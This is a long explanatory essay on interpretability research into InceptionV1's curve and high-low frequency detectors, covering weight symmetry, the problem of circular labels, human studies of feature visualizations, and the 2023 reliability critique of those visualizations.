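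The handmade units' success on simple drawings is weaker evidence that InceptionV1 follows the same recipe, because different computations can produce similar responses to such drawings. For example, a single large arc-shaped filter would also respond to some drawn arcs. Evidence for the recipe must therefore also come from InceptionV1's learned weights, which do show the expected arrangement of excitation and inhibition. The handmade units cope less well with colour and texture, so the recipe explains the curve detectors' preference for an orientation better than their claimed generality.

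### Weights that rotate

A small program could fill in so many weights partly because the same pattern recurs at different angles. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, use the term equivariance for this. Let f(x) be the list of the ten curve detectors' activations at one place in image x, and let r be a rotation by a tenth of a turn. Then, approximately,

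f(r · x) = r · f(x)

On the left, r turns the image. On the right, it moves each activation one place along the list. This is what the experiment with rotated photographs found. The weights have a similar symmetry:

W(a → b) ≈ W(r · a → r · b)

Here a is an earlier unit at some position in the window, b is a later unit, and r replaces both with their rotated counterparts and rotates the position too. Training gave different channels rotated copies of each other's weights, although the design of InceptionV1 doesn't force this pattern.

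The equivariance article shows the weights for four curve detectors a quarter turn apart. Early curve detectors with the same orientation excite each one, and those with the opposite orientation inhibit it. The arc formed by the weights rotates from one detector to the next.

The researchers acknowledge that they chose these four for their clean weights and even spacing. Quarter turns are also the easiest case, because a five-by-five grid fits exactly onto itself after a quarter turn. It doesn't after a turn of 36 degrees, so the weights of neighbouring detectors can match only roughly. Olah and colleagues warn that readers who treat the units in a family as copies may miss a small exception or slightly different wiring in one of them. The team did publish the 50 strongest incoming connections of each unit in the early layers, so sceptics can look at units the team didn't pick.

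Olah and colleagues also used these ideas to make a prediction. They trained a new network in which half the units had to come in 16 rotated copies and the other half had to ignore rotation. It classified images very poorly, but its version of layer 3b contained counterparts of InceptionV1's curve detectors, boundary detectors and several other families. The design guaranteed the rotated copies, so the prediction was only about which features would appear. The article includes no tuning curves for the counterparts, so it is hard to tell how closely they match InceptionV1's features.

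### A case nobody expected

The team did not expect to find high-low frequency detectors, which makes them a useful comparison if one worries that researchers find curve detectors in the weights because they expect curves. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes fifteen units in layer 3a that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth or blurred areas on the other, for example a hummingbird's feathers against an out-of-focus background.

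Most of the strong weights into one of these units, 3a:110, come from two groups of third-layer units. One group excites it from the left and inhibits it from the right, and the other does the reverse. The same two groups also connect to the other detectors in the family, with the pattern rotated to a different angle. Anyone can see this rotation without knowing what the input units detect, because the inputs stay the same and only the positions of the weights change.

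The researchers checked the grouping with non-negative matrix factorisation, a method that approximates a large table of numbers using a few simple components:

W(p, c) ≈ S₁(p) · C₁(c) + S₂(p) · C₂(c)

W(p, c) is the weight from input channel c at position p. C₁ and C₂, which can't be negative, measure how strongly each channel belongs to each group. S₁ and S₂ record where each group excites or inhibits the detector. The calculation uses only the weights, so the groups don't depend on how anyone interprets a picture. A narrow step between the two layers of InceptionV1 may make the groups look cleaner, but the researchers found similar groups in networks without it.

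Feature visualizations suggested that one group of inputs responds to fine patterns and the other to coarse ones. The team then measured each group's response to drawn wave patterns with different wavelengths and angles. The first group responded to short wavelengths and the second to long ones, and the angle made little difference. Both the visualizations and the responses to drawn patterns therefore support the names of the inputs.

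Unit 181 in the third layer was an exception. It seems to detect a contrast between two textures, so the researchers expected its weights to detector 3a:70 to form a positive stripe down the middle, where fine and coarse areas meet. Instead, its weights resemble those of the units that respond to fine patterns. The researchers guess that it may respond more strongly to fine patterns. The mismatch shows that weights can conflict with a unit's name, so the names don't completely determine how researchers read the weights.

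### When the names of the inputs make the argument circular

The team's diagrams usually represent each neuron by its feature visualization, which Voss and colleagues compare to a variable name in a program. A misleading visualization would change how readers interpret everything connected to that neuron.

In the toy example, suppose the units we called "rising" really respond to falling lines, and vice versa. The same weights would then describe a valley detector. If all the line units really responded to strands of fur, the same weights would describe a detector of curved fur.

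If the names of the 3a units come from visualizations, the evidence from the weights into 3b:379 also depends on visualizations, in this case of units one layer earlier. This isn't strictly circular, because the names of the 3a units didn't come from 3b:379.

The argument from weights becomes circular if it runs in both directions, because two labels can then support each other even if both are wrong. Olah and colleagues also count outgoing weights as evidence, since the curve detectors feed units that respond to circles, spirals and curved surfaces. Someone who applied both kinds of argument carelessly could call a 3a unit a curve detector because it feeds the curve detectors in 3b, and call the 3b units curve detectors because they take input from curve detectors in 3a.

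The orderly weights are some evidence that the units weren't named haphazardly. Four orientations can be assigned to four early curve detectors in 24 ways, and in only one does every later detector receive excitation from its own orientation. Haphazard names would probably have produced a disorderly pattern, although the chance of a match can't be put at 1 in 24, because the researchers chose units with clean weights. But an error common to all the names would leave the pattern just as orderly. For example, the weights would still form neat arcs if every "line" unit responded to fur.

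Tracing the computation back to the pixels deals with that problem. Researchers can view the first layer's filters directly, without optimising an image. Suppose a filter measures how much brighter the left half of a patch is than the right half. Call the difference d. The filter outputs max(0, d), and another filter with the opposite weights outputs max(0, −d). A unit in the second layer that adds the two computes

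max(0, d) + max(0, −d) = |d|

A unit that combines opposite vertical-edge filters responds to a vertical edge whichever side is brighter. Many second-layer units in InceptionV1 combine opposite filters in this way. A third-layer unit that adds up such edges along a row of positions responds to a line, and the same reasoning continues through layer 3a to layer 3b. At each step, researchers can name a unit based on its weights and the names they have already justified for earlier units. *Shape processing algorithms in V4 derived from neural network models* describes a similar analysis of another image classifier, AlexNet, which traces the responses of third-layer units back to edge-like filters in the first layer.

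The objection about names is weak for 3b:379, because the unit is only five layers from the pixels and the team studied the families of units in between. They also measured how the curve detectors in the third layer and in 3a respond to drawn curves, so evidence other than visualizations supports those names. The handmade network also starts from the pixels.

The trace is less clear in practice than in the example. InceptionV1's first-layer filters are messy, so the equivariance article shows a set of cleaner ones from a different version of the network. Small errors in reading one layer can also carry over into the next, which makes the method less reliable for units much deeper in the network.

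### What reading the weights leaves out

Many of the weights in these diagrams are what Voss and colleagues call expanded weights, which combine two steps of the network into one. They leave out the zeroing of negative values between those steps, so they can hide a real connection.

Voss and colleagues give the example of 3b:345, which detects boundaries between objects using input from high-low frequency detectors facing both ways. Suppose that fine texture on the left excites detector A with weight +1 and inhibits detector B with weight −1, and that the boundary detector adds their outputs. The expanded weight from fine texture on the left is 1 − 1 = 0, so there appears to be no connection. In the network, however, A outputs 1 and B outputs max(0, −1) = 0, so the boundary detector receives 1.

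A weight also shows only what an input would do if it were active. A strong connection from a channel that hardly ever fires may make little difference to the network. Outgoing weights have the same limitation. Of the 20 units in 3b with the strongest overall connections from the high-low frequency detectors, eight help to detect boundaries, and *High-Low Frequency Detectors* concludes that this is the family's main role. To find out whether the network relies on a unit, researchers have to change the unit and see what happens. In one example from Olah's talk, removing a detector of right-facing heads and necks caused the network to misclassify animals that faced right. That result doesn't depend on how anyone interprets the unit's visualization, but it concerns a head detector rather than a curve detector.

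The biggest gap in this evidence is the large number of small weights. Layer 3a has 256 channels, so a 3b unit with a five-by-five window has 25 × 256 = 6,400 expanded weights. Researchers generally look at the largest. Olah and colleagues saw nothing in the weights to suggest that anything besides curves would make the curve detectors fire, but they note that they don't understand the role of many smaller weights.

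How much these could matter depends on whether they work together. Suppose that 100 of the weights have a size of 1, the other 6,300 have a size of 0.02, and every input outputs 1. The large weights can contribute at most 100. If the small ones have random signs, they mostly cancel out and typically contribute about 0.02 × √6,300, or 1.6. If they all have the same sign, they contribute 126, which is more than all the large ones together. (These numbers are invented, but training adjusts all the weights at once, so it could coordinate the small ones.)

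This leaves the purity claim less secure than the claim that curves excite the units. The large weights explain why a curve makes 3b:379 fire, but they can't rule out a weaker response to something else, and neither can the hand-labelled photographs. Voss and colleagues say they don't know how much the small weights contribute, and they think polysemantic neurons are a reason to suspect the contribution could be important.

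Some later evidence suggests that most connections matter little for any one task. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* removed connections from AlexNet separately for each category the network can assign. For the median category, 5 percent of the connections were enough to reach 85 percent of the full network's score on a test of whether the reduced circuit could stand in for the original. But 85 percent is still well below the full network's score, and a connection that is useless for one category may be essential for another.

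Other researchers have become more pessimistic about reading weights directly. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) discuss interference weights, which arise because features share neurons rather than because one feature helps compute another. They consider these weights a central problem in explaining how a model works in general. They adopted their more recent method, which explains a model's behaviour on one example at a time, mainly to avoid them.

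Researchers can also train networks that have fewer weights to explain. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained language models with most of their weights fixed at zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections, and found small circuits that they could interpret. InceptionV1 wasn't trained this way, but Gao and colleagues have preliminary results from linking their sparse models to ordinary ones, which might eventually let researchers use a sparse model to explain an existing network.

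## What did the experiments with people find, and what do they imply about neurons?

The people who made the pictures of curve detectors also interpreted them, after months of studying the units. If a feature visualization conveys what a unit responds to, someone unfamiliar with the unit should be able to use it to predict how the unit will respond to a new photograph. A group at the University of Tübingen tested this in two studies of InceptionV1, using the 2017 method to make the visualizations. Geirhos worked on both studies before the 2023 critique.

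### Matching photographs to a unit

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, used a forced-choice task. Participants saw nine images that strongly excite a unit and nine that push its activation as low as possible. They had to choose which of two photographs also excites the unit strongly, so guessing would be correct 50 percent of the time. After each trial, they learned whether they had been right.

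The reference images at the sides were feature visualizations in some trials and photographs in others, and the remaining trials had no reference images. The photographs came from ImageNet, the collection of labelled images used in the 2014 competition. Borowski and colleagues had meant them only as a baseline.

Ten people who already knew about convolutional networks took part in the main experiment. They chose correctly in 82 percent of trials with visualizations and 92 percent with photographs, and did little better than chance with no references. When they were right, they were about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs and much more often very confident. So the visualizations helped, but less than photographs, the simplest alternative. This is consistent with a theorem from the 2023 critique, because the theorem is about what visualizations can guarantee for every possible network.

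A further experiment with 23 people, 13 of whom had no experience with such networks, varied the images shown. When participants saw only one strongly activating image, they answered correctly 64 percent of the time if it was a visualization and 73 percent if it was a photograph. With the full set of eighteen images, they got 72 percent right using visualizations and 91 percent using photographs. Participants did better with photographs in all four arrangements tested, and experts did not differ significantly from lay people. The 72 percent score for visualizations was ten points below the 82 percent in the main experiment. The further experiment used mostly different units, so the main experiment's score probably depends a good deal on which units people see.

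The photographs may have had an unfair advantage, because the images people had to judge were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that explaining a unit mainly means explaining what it does with natural images. That is a good answer if the question is which pictures are more useful, but the gap still partly measures how easily people match photographs with photographs. Someone might fail to recognise a curve in a photograph after seeing it only in the strange style of an optimised image. *Feature Visualization*, which introduced its recipe for optimising images in 2017, had itself granted that dataset examples have a "big advantage" in showing the variety of things that excite a unit.

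The visualizations also activated the units about ten times as strongly as the photographs did. Borowski and colleagues tried to remove this difference by stopping the optimisation as soon as an image reached the photographs' activation level, but the resulting images hardly resembled anything meaningful. An image can therefore activate a unit as strongly as the photographs that activate it most, while containing almost nothing a person would recognise. Readable shapes appear only when the optimiser pushes activation well past that level.

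### Getting the answer by elimination

The matching task has a flaw that went unnoticed for several years. If the images on the left all show corn, and so does one of the two photographs in the middle, a participant can pick the other photograph without any idea of what the unit detects.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* by replacing the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of the ranking, around number 25,000 of 50,000, which contain little or no information about what the unit detects. People should then have scored 50 percent, but they scored 60.0 percent on units from ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and 53.6 percent on units from ViT-B/32, a vision transformer.

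Both networks came from a larger study by Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), *Scale Alone Does Not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. As Colin and colleagues describe it, the study used the matching task on nine models, with 80 units from each, and concluded that more capable models are not necessarily easier to interpret. People scored 83 percent on ResNet-50 and 80 percent on ViT-B/32. If each score is measured from the network's own baseline, the order reverses:

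ResNet-50: 83 − 60.0 = 23.0 points

ViT-B/32: 80 − 53.6 = 26.4 points

That doesn't refute the conclusion about capability, but it does mean that small differences between models in the 2023 study are hard to trust.

The same flaw affects the earlier results on InceptionV1. A crude model gives a sense of how much. Suppose that a participant either knows the answer because of the reference images, in a fraction k of trials, or falls back on other clues that give the right answer with probability g. The overall accuracy p is then

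p = k + (1 − k) · g, so k = (p − g) / (1 − g)

If g is 0.5, participants in the main experiment got the answer from the reference images in 64 percent of trials with visualizations and 84 percent of trials with photographs. If elimination raises g to 0.6, as it did for ResNet-50, the figures fall to 55 and 80 percent. Nobody has measured g for InceptionV1. Participants therefore understood somewhat less than their scores suggest. Three of them said the images on the left were important to their decisions.

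Elimination can't be the whole reason photographs did better, though, because they also did better in the arrangements with no images on the left, where there was nothing to eliminate.

### Which units the participants saw

Critics had long suspected that papers on feature visualization show only the units with the prettiest pictures. Borowski and colleagues therefore chose 36 of the 45 units in their main experiment at random and picked the other nine by hand because their visualizations looked interpretable. Most of these nine came from the appendix to *Feature Visualization*.

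People did slightly better on the hand-picked units, but the difference was significant only when the team analysed visualizations and photographs together (p = 0.035). They conclude that hand-picking may have a small effect.

This comparison supports only limited conclusions about the curve detectors. Each layer of InceptionV1 from 3a onwards has four parallel branches. Three of them end in filters of 1 by 1, 3 by 3 and 5 by 5 positions, and the fourth, the pooling branch, first keeps only the largest activation in each small neighbourhood. The nine units hand-picked for being interpretable all came from the pooling branch, so they included none of the curve detectors, which are in the 5-by-5 branch. The main experiment included only one unit from the 5-by-5 branch of layer 3b, and it was unit 390, not unit 379. The further experiment included no units from layer 3b.

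The comparison shows that choosing pooling units with clear-looking pictures makes little difference to how well people predict them. This is a reason to distrust a clear picture as a sign that one understands the unit. The result is much weaker evidence about a unit that researchers chose because they could measure it in a dozen ways.

Results also varied widely between units, which the averages don't show. For unit 451 in layer 4d, four of ten people answered correctly with visualizations and nine of ten with photographs. The counts were reversed for unit 844 in layer 5b. These counts are noisy, with only ten answers per unit and condition, but photographs are evidently not better for every unit.

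Unit 189 in layer 3a is more relevant to curve detectors, because it sits one layer below them and seems to depend on orientation. Its photographs clearly contrast horizontal stripes with vertical ones, but the direction of the lines in its visualizations looks random. Borowski and colleagues had expected early layers to be easy for visualizations, but they weren't. They suspect that the diversity term and settings not tuned for each layer may have spoiled some of the images.

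People's own impressions were no more favourable. Before the experiment, participants rated how well the visualizations of three units explained photographs that excite the same units, on a scale from −100 to +100. The ratings varied widely between people and averaged near zero, even though all three units came from the hand-picked collection. Borowski and colleagues say they were often surprised that participants found the right answer at all.

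### Covering part of a photograph

People can match photographs without knowing what in them activates the unit. A participant who sees nine photographs of dogs and then picks the dog will be right whether the unit responds to the dog's eyes, its fur or the lawn behind it. Visualizations are supposed to distinguish these possibilities better than photographs do. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested that claim next. The idea grew out of comments on the earlier study, and the project page thanks Olah as one of the commenters.

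The team took a photograph that strongly excites a unit and covered part of it with a plain square 90 pixels wide, about 16 percent of the image. They tried the square in every position and kept two copies of the photograph, one where the unit's activation was lowest and one where it was highest. Participants saw nine reference images and had to choose the copy that excites the unit more. Suppose a photograph of a dog on a lawn gives an activation of 100, which falls to 20 when the square covers the dog's eyes and to 95 when it covers part of the lawn. Anyone who knows that the unit detects eyes will choose the copy with the square over the lawn.

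Zimmermann and colleagues reason that someone who understands what causes a unit to fire should be able to predict the effect of an intervention such as covering part of an image. They tested 18 units, two from each of nine layers. They recruited 323 people online, and their main analysis covers 50 people in each of five conditions. The two first authors also completed every condition to estimate how well a motivated expert could do.

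Because online participants can be careless, Zimmermann and colleagues first repeated the matching experiment with 260 of them. These participants scored 84 percent with photographs and 65 percent with visualizations. Laboratory participants had also done better with photographs, but by a smaller margin.

The percentages of correct answers in the occlusion experiment were much closer together (each is uncertain by 3 to 5 points):

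| Reference images | Online participants | The two first authors |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualizations | 67 | 69 |
| Photographs | 67 | 73 |
| Five photographs and four visualizations | 67 | 68 |
| Photographs blurred except for one important patch | 66 | 70 |
| None | 60 | 62 |

Among the online participants, the only significant difference was between having some reference images and having none. With g at 0.60, the formula above implies that participants got the answer from the visualizations in about one trial in six. Researchers commonly use photographs and visualizations together, but participants did no better with both than with either alone.

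People reached 60 percent without any references because they can get some clues from the photograph itself. Zimmermann and colleagues calculated the accuracy of a few simple rules that use no information about the unit. Always choosing the copy that leaves the most prominent object visible gives 63 percent, as does always choosing the copy in which the square hides the region with less contrast. Both results are within four points of the accuracy of people who saw nine visualizations.

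The team also measured how often people made the same choices, using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.33 among participants who saw photographs, 0.28 among those who saw nothing, and 0.14 among those who saw visualizations. If people chose both options equally often, two participants agreed in about 67 percent of trials with photographs and 57 percent with visualizations. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that people use photographs more consistently because they are used to them. Whatever the reason, the low agreement is a problem when one researcher looks at a visualization and writes down what the unit detects, because another researcher might have written something else.

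### How much the occlusion result counts against the causal claim

The circuits researchers assumed that visualizations isolate causes in a form that people can read. If they do, they should have helped people more than photographs did in this experiment, but they didn't. The causal information may still be in the images even if people fail to extract it. Researchers would also have to extract it, however, and the two who designed the experiment scored four points lower with visualizations than with photographs.

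The design has weaknesses that make an advantage hard to detect. When a unit responds to a texture spread evenly across the photograph, the square removes about the same amount of it in every position, and the two copies might give activations of 83 and 86. Even someone who understood the unit well could not reliably tell them apart. People tended to score higher when the two activations were further apart, especially for units in the pooling branch. The average of 67 percent therefore combines fair questions with some that were nearly impossible to answer.

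The overall result also averages over very different units. People did about as well as chance or slightly better on most of them. They did clearly worse than chance on one pooling unit in layer 3b, so something in the images was misleading them. But they did very well on one in layer 5a that appears to respond to yellow and black.

The experiment never gave people a correct description of the unit in words, so nobody knows how well someone who understood the unit would score. All the reference images were poor if that score is 95 percent, but if it is 72 percent, they were nearly as good as they could be, and the experiment could hardly have shown that one kind was better than another. Given the margins of error, it could also have missed an advantage of a few points.

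Photographs don't normally contain plain squares, so the covered images could have confused the network. Zimmermann and colleagues compared its five most likely labels for the covered and uncovered versions of each image, and found some overlap for 97.8 percent of images. This check is lenient and concerns the network's output rather than the unit, but it makes widespread confusion unlikely.

These weaknesses apply to photographs and visualizations alike. Visualizations could still have a small advantage in revealing causes, but the weaknesses are not evidence of one, and people who claim the advantage need to support it. The result also doesn't show that photographs reveal causes well. They did no better than visualizations here, although they had been much better for matching.

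### Measurements on newer models

Colin and colleagues dropped the forced choice because of the problem with elimination. They studied six vision transformers. Two were trained in the traditional way, on labelled images, and four were foundation models, which are trained on very large datasets and serve as the basis for many applications. The team tested features from sparse autoencoders instead of single neurons. Their analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

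Participants saw a feature visualization, nine photographs that strongly activate the feature, and heatmaps showing where in each photograph it was active. Some of them then had to click on the place in a new photograph where they thought the feature would appear. Let p be the fraction of the photograph's pixels with a lower heatmap value than the clicked spot, and m the same fraction for a spot of average value. The score is

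s = 0.5 · p / m, if p is less than m

s = 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − m) / (1 − m), otherwise

A click on a spot of average value scores 0.5 and a click on the hottest spot scores 1. If m is 0.70 and someone clicks where p is 0.91, the score is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.21 / 0.30, or 0.85.

On a scale of 0 to 100, the larger of the two traditional models had a median score of 86. The foundation models of the same size scored between 71 and 80. Other participants described the features in their own words. The larger traditional model again beat every foundation model, both in how well the descriptions fitted the images and in how much people agreed. Accuracy at classifying images didn't predict any of these scores, though with only six models a moderate relationship would be easy to miss.

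Locality, meaning how concentrated a feature's activity is within the image, did predict the clicking scores, with a correlation of 0.91. This fits the occlusion experiment, where people did better when one square removed much more of the response than the other. A feature may simply be easier to understand when people can see where it is.

People's confidence in their descriptions was a poor guide to their performance. They were most confident about DINOv2, a foundation model that ranked last on both the clicking task and agreement between descriptions. Feeling certain about what a visualization shows is therefore probably weak evidence of being right.

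Every participant saw visualizations, photographs and heatmaps together, so the study can't show which of them helped, an important limitation for the dispute about InceptionV1. The written descriptions are closer than multiple-choice answers to the labels that circuits researchers give to units. But Colin and colleagues scored each description by having another model compare it with the part of each top photograph where the feature was most active, so a description of something that regularly appears in the same spot as what actually activates the feature could score well.

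### From predictions to claims about a unit

These experiments measured how well people can predict what units do after looking at pictures of them, and the units were mostly a random sample. None of the experiments tested whether a particular claim about a particular unit is true. A picture can help people predict what a unit does even if it isn't an accurate account of the unit. A unit can also have a simple function that its picture fails to convey.

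Unit 3a:189 probably has a simple function but poor visualizations. Someone who saw only those visualizations might conclude that the unit detects nothing in particular. Poor visualizations are therefore not evidence that neurons are meaningless. If anything, the matching experiment mildly supports the circuits program's claim about features. With photographs as a guide, people could predict the behaviour of units chosen mostly at random 92 percent of the time. Even if they reached some answers by elimination, that would be surprising if the units responded to nothing a person could perceive. The circuits researchers also used photographs throughout their work.

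But a score of 92 percent doesn't show that people understood the units correctly. Someone who saw only cat faces and took the polysemantic unit 4e:55 for a cat detector would be right in every trial that tested it with a cat. The same problem arises with the dog and the lawn. A false description will get the same score as a true one if it picks out the same photographs.

The matching task also used only extreme cases. In each trial, the photograph that activated the unit more strongly came from roughly the top 110 of 50,000, and the other came from the bottom 20. Even a perfect score for 3b:379 would not have reduced the doubts about that unit, which concern its weak activations.

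Cammarata's blind labelling was closer to the right test, because it covered the whole range of activations and began from a stated description of the unit. A stronger version would give one group of strangers the description "a curve facing this way" and another group a rival description, such as "any edge at this angle". Both groups would predict the unit's response to the same photographs. If the curve description didn't produce better predictions than its rival, that would count against the claim that the unit detects curves, not just against a way of illustrating it.

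The occlusion result weakens the evidence for a label more when the label depends on someone inferring from a picture what activates the unit. Olah, for example, used a visualization to decide that unit 4b:409 detects whole dogs' heads. Participants in the occlusion experiment had to make much the same kind of judgement, and visualizations helped them no more than photographs did. The label for 4b:409 may still be correct, but the visualization supports it less than Olah thought. The result weakens the evidence for 3b:379 less, because the evidence from drawn curves doesn't depend on anyone interpreting an optimised image.

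## What does the 2023 reliability paper show about ordinary networks?

The experiments with people measured what someone can learn by looking at a feature visualization. In *Don't trust your eyes* (released in 2023 and presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024), Geirhos and colleagues studied how networks process these images. They measured activations in an unaltered InceptionV1, altered other networks to make the visualizations misleading, and proved theorems about how little a function's maximum reveals about the rest of the function. Only the InceptionV1 measurements are direct evidence about an ordinary network.

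### Following an image through the network

If a visualization explains how a network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same intermediate units as photographs of cats do, such as units that respond to paws. If it activates the cat output through quite different units, it shows a process that doesn't occur when the network is given photographs of cats.

Geirhos and colleagues tested visualizations of units in the last layer, because we know from the training labels what each of those units should respond to. They picked 10 of the 1,000 classes at random, made 10 visualizations for each with the 2017 method, and recorded activations throughout the network. They left out photographs that the network had misclassified. They estimated that comparing every pair of photographs would take about 1,800 years, so they compared a sample.

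Their measure of similarity was Spearman's rank correlation, which ranks the units by activation in each image and compares the rankings. When there are no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of units and d is the difference between a unit's ranks in the two images. The result is 1 if the order is the same, −1 if it is reversed, and around 0 if the rankings are unrelated. Here is an invented layer of four units:

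| Image | Paws | Whiskers | Sky | Wheels | ρ with cat photograph A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat photograph A | 9 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Cat photograph B | 6 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Aeroplane photograph | 0 | 1 | 8 | 5 | −0.8 |
| Cat visualization | 30 | 10 | 5 | 20 | 0.4 |

The visualization's activations are much larger than the photographs', but that makes no difference, because only the order counts.

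A correlation of 0.4 means little by itself, so the team put it on a scale. They set the similarity of photographs from different classes to 0 and that of photographs from the same class to 1:

s = (ρ_vis − ρ_diff) / (ρ_same − ρ_diff)

In the invented layer, s = (0.4 + 0.8) / (0.8 + 0.8) = 0.75, so this visualization would do fairly well.

In InceptionV1, an ordinary network, the similarity score s stayed near 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. In many of the early and middle layers, the activations for a "cat" visualization were about as similar to those for cat photographs as the activations for pizza photographs were. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result. Geirhos's team concluded that feature visualization "does not explain how neural networks process natural images".

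The rise in agreement over the last third of the layers is only mildly reassuring. The visualizations were built to excite the class unit, which photographs of the class also excite, so we should expect some agreement near the output whatever happened in earlier layers.

### What a low score measures

The low scores in the earliest layers are the least worrying. These layers respond to edges and colours, and two photographs of cats may not share many more of those than a photograph of a cat and one of a pizza. ρ_same and ρ_diff, the two ends of the scale, are then close together, so a small change in ρ_vis changes the score a lot. If ρ_same is 0.22 and ρ_diff is 0.20, a fall in ρ_vis from 0.20 to 0.19 lowers the score from 0 to −0.5. The team excluded the few layers where the gap was below 0.01, but a gap of 0.02 causes a similar problem. They also accept that a visualization may differ from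 photographs in its low-level features. Their criticism concerns later layers, which the circuits researchers had described as responding to parts of objects and other complex things.

Differences in position may also lower the score. The correlation covers every cell of every channel's grid (802,816 values in the first layer), so two images that activate the same channels in different places will get a low score. Photographs of one class often share a layout, with the subject near the middle. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) points out that standard visualizations tend to repeat the same pattern across the image. Some of the gap could therefore come from layout. Comparing each channel's highest activation, wherever it occurs, would show how much.

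The measure also counts units that have nothing to do with the class. If most photographs of cows include grass, units that respond to grass make those photographs more similar to one another. A visualization that showed a cow and no grass would lose points, even though leaving out irrelevant scenery was supposed to be a strength of optimisation. Geirhos and colleagues describe the opposite problem. If a unit responds only to grass but its visualization shows a realistic cow on grass, the visualization passes. They call their comparison a sanity check, which a trustworthy method must pass but an untrustworthy one might pass too. The grass example suggests that a good visualization could also lose some points, but missing scenery seems unlikely to explain a score near zero across so many layers.

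### Whether unusual images would fail anyway

A reviewer asked whether the visualizations failed just because they were unlike the network's training data. The team repeated the analysis with photographs from two other collections. ImageNet-V2 has the same classes as ImageNet, but classifiers typically do 10 to 15 percent worse on it. NINCO contains only things outside ImageNet's classes, so it is further from the training data.

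Geirhos and colleagues recalculated both ends of the scale using each new collection. Photographs of the same class were still much more similar to one another than the visualizations were to ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers. They concluded that a simple shift in the kind of image can't explain the result. Either unfamiliarity plays no role, or the visualizations are much further from ImageNet than NINCO is.

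The second possibility seems quite likely, because the visualizations in the Tübingen experiments excited units about ten times as strongly as the best photographs did. The control also doesn't quite match the original comparison, because it compares unfamiliar photographs with each other rather than unfamiliar images with familiar ones. A closer control would compare, say, pencil sketches of cats with photographs of cats. If sketches that the network labels correctly also scored near 0, a low score would be weaker evidence that an image misrepresents its class.

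Even if feature visualizations fail because they are so strange that the network processes them differently, they are still a poor guide to how it processes photographs.

### Why the result doesn't settle the case of 3b:379

Layer 3b scores low in this plot. Its score measures how the layer responds to an image optimised for a class unit at the end of the network. Nobody tested how the network responds to images optimised for units in 3b, so the low score doesn't show that the visualizations of curve detectors failed.

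Feature visualization might work better on early units, because an optimiser working on 3b:379 can exploit oddities in only a few layers, rather than in every layer of the network, as it can for a class unit. Even so, the visualizations of unit 3a:189, which is one layer earlier still, didn't show the direction of the lines that the unit seems to respond to.

A direct test for 3b:379 would compare how much each earlier unit contributes to its response (the earlier unit's activation multiplied by its weight) in photographs and in visualizations. A researcher would first collect photographs in which people, without seeing the activations, had found a curve of the preferred orientation. The researcher would then align each photograph and visualization so that the same cell of 3b:379 responds to the curve, and list the contributions from layer 3a. The similarity between the lists for two of these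 photographs would set the top of a scale, and photographs of curves facing other ways could set the bottom. The visualizations' score on this scale would show whether they excite the unit by the same route as real curves. Repeating this for the layers before 3a would show whether the routes separate earlier.

Using contributions instead of raw activations solves the problem of the grass, because a 3a unit that doesn't affect 3b:379 contributes nothing. Lining up the images corrects for differences in position. Cammarata and colleagues had already calculated such contributions for photographs, so the test wouldn't need a new technique.

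The result might not be a simple pass or fail. Suppose that in photographs 60 percent of the positive contributions come from early curve detectors, 30 percent from line detectors and 10 percent from units sensitive to colour contrast. If the figures for the visualizations were 50, 25 and 25, the visualizations would be right about the curve and would exaggerate the colour. If they were 5, 10 and 85, the curve in the picture would have little to do with why the picture excites the unit. (All these percentages are invented.)

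Nobody seems to have published this comparison for hidden units (those between the input and the output). The closest later work is *Feature Accentuation* (2024), which repeated the layer-by-layer comparison on InceptionV1 with 50 classes instead of 10, but again on class units. Ordinary visualizations did badly again, which makes it less likely that the original result was due to the particular ten classes used, but provides no new evidence about layer 3b.

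### Visualizations that take more natural routes

The same work tested a different kind of optimised image, one that starts from a photograph x₀ instead of random noise. The optimiser maximises

a(x) − λ ‖f(x) − f(x₀)‖

where a is the activation of the chosen unit, f lists the activations in an early layer (here 3a), and λ sets the penalty for moving away from the photograph. With λ at zero, the images drifted towards the unnatural routes of ordinary visualizations. With a moderate penalty, 1,751 such images were on average more similar to photographs of their class than those photographs were to one another.

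This success came partly from the method, because the images began as correctly classified photographs of the class and the penalty kept them close to those photographs. The researchers excluded each image's similarity to its own starting photograph, which would have been trivially high, but starting from a photograph of the class still gave the images an advantage.

A picture can also take a natural route through the network and still be misleading. Given a photograph of an iguana, feature accentuation can produce something that looks like part of a school bus, although the network detected nothing like a school bus in the original. *Feature Accentuation* therefore recommends showing the changes only in areas that mattered to the unit's response to the original photograph.

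Görgün and colleagues found a more basic problem in other networks, which often misclassified visualizations of their own class units. This can happen because an optimiser that makes the unit for "candle" respond strongly can make another class unit respond even more strongly. ResNet-50 assigned the intended class to only 21 percent of images made with the standard 2017 approach and 29 percent of those made with a newer method called MACO. Among the five networks tested, the best result for either method was 66 percent. Confusion between similar classes can explain some of these errors, but Görgün's team also saw predictions unrelated to the intended class, which they attributed to irrelevant features in the images.

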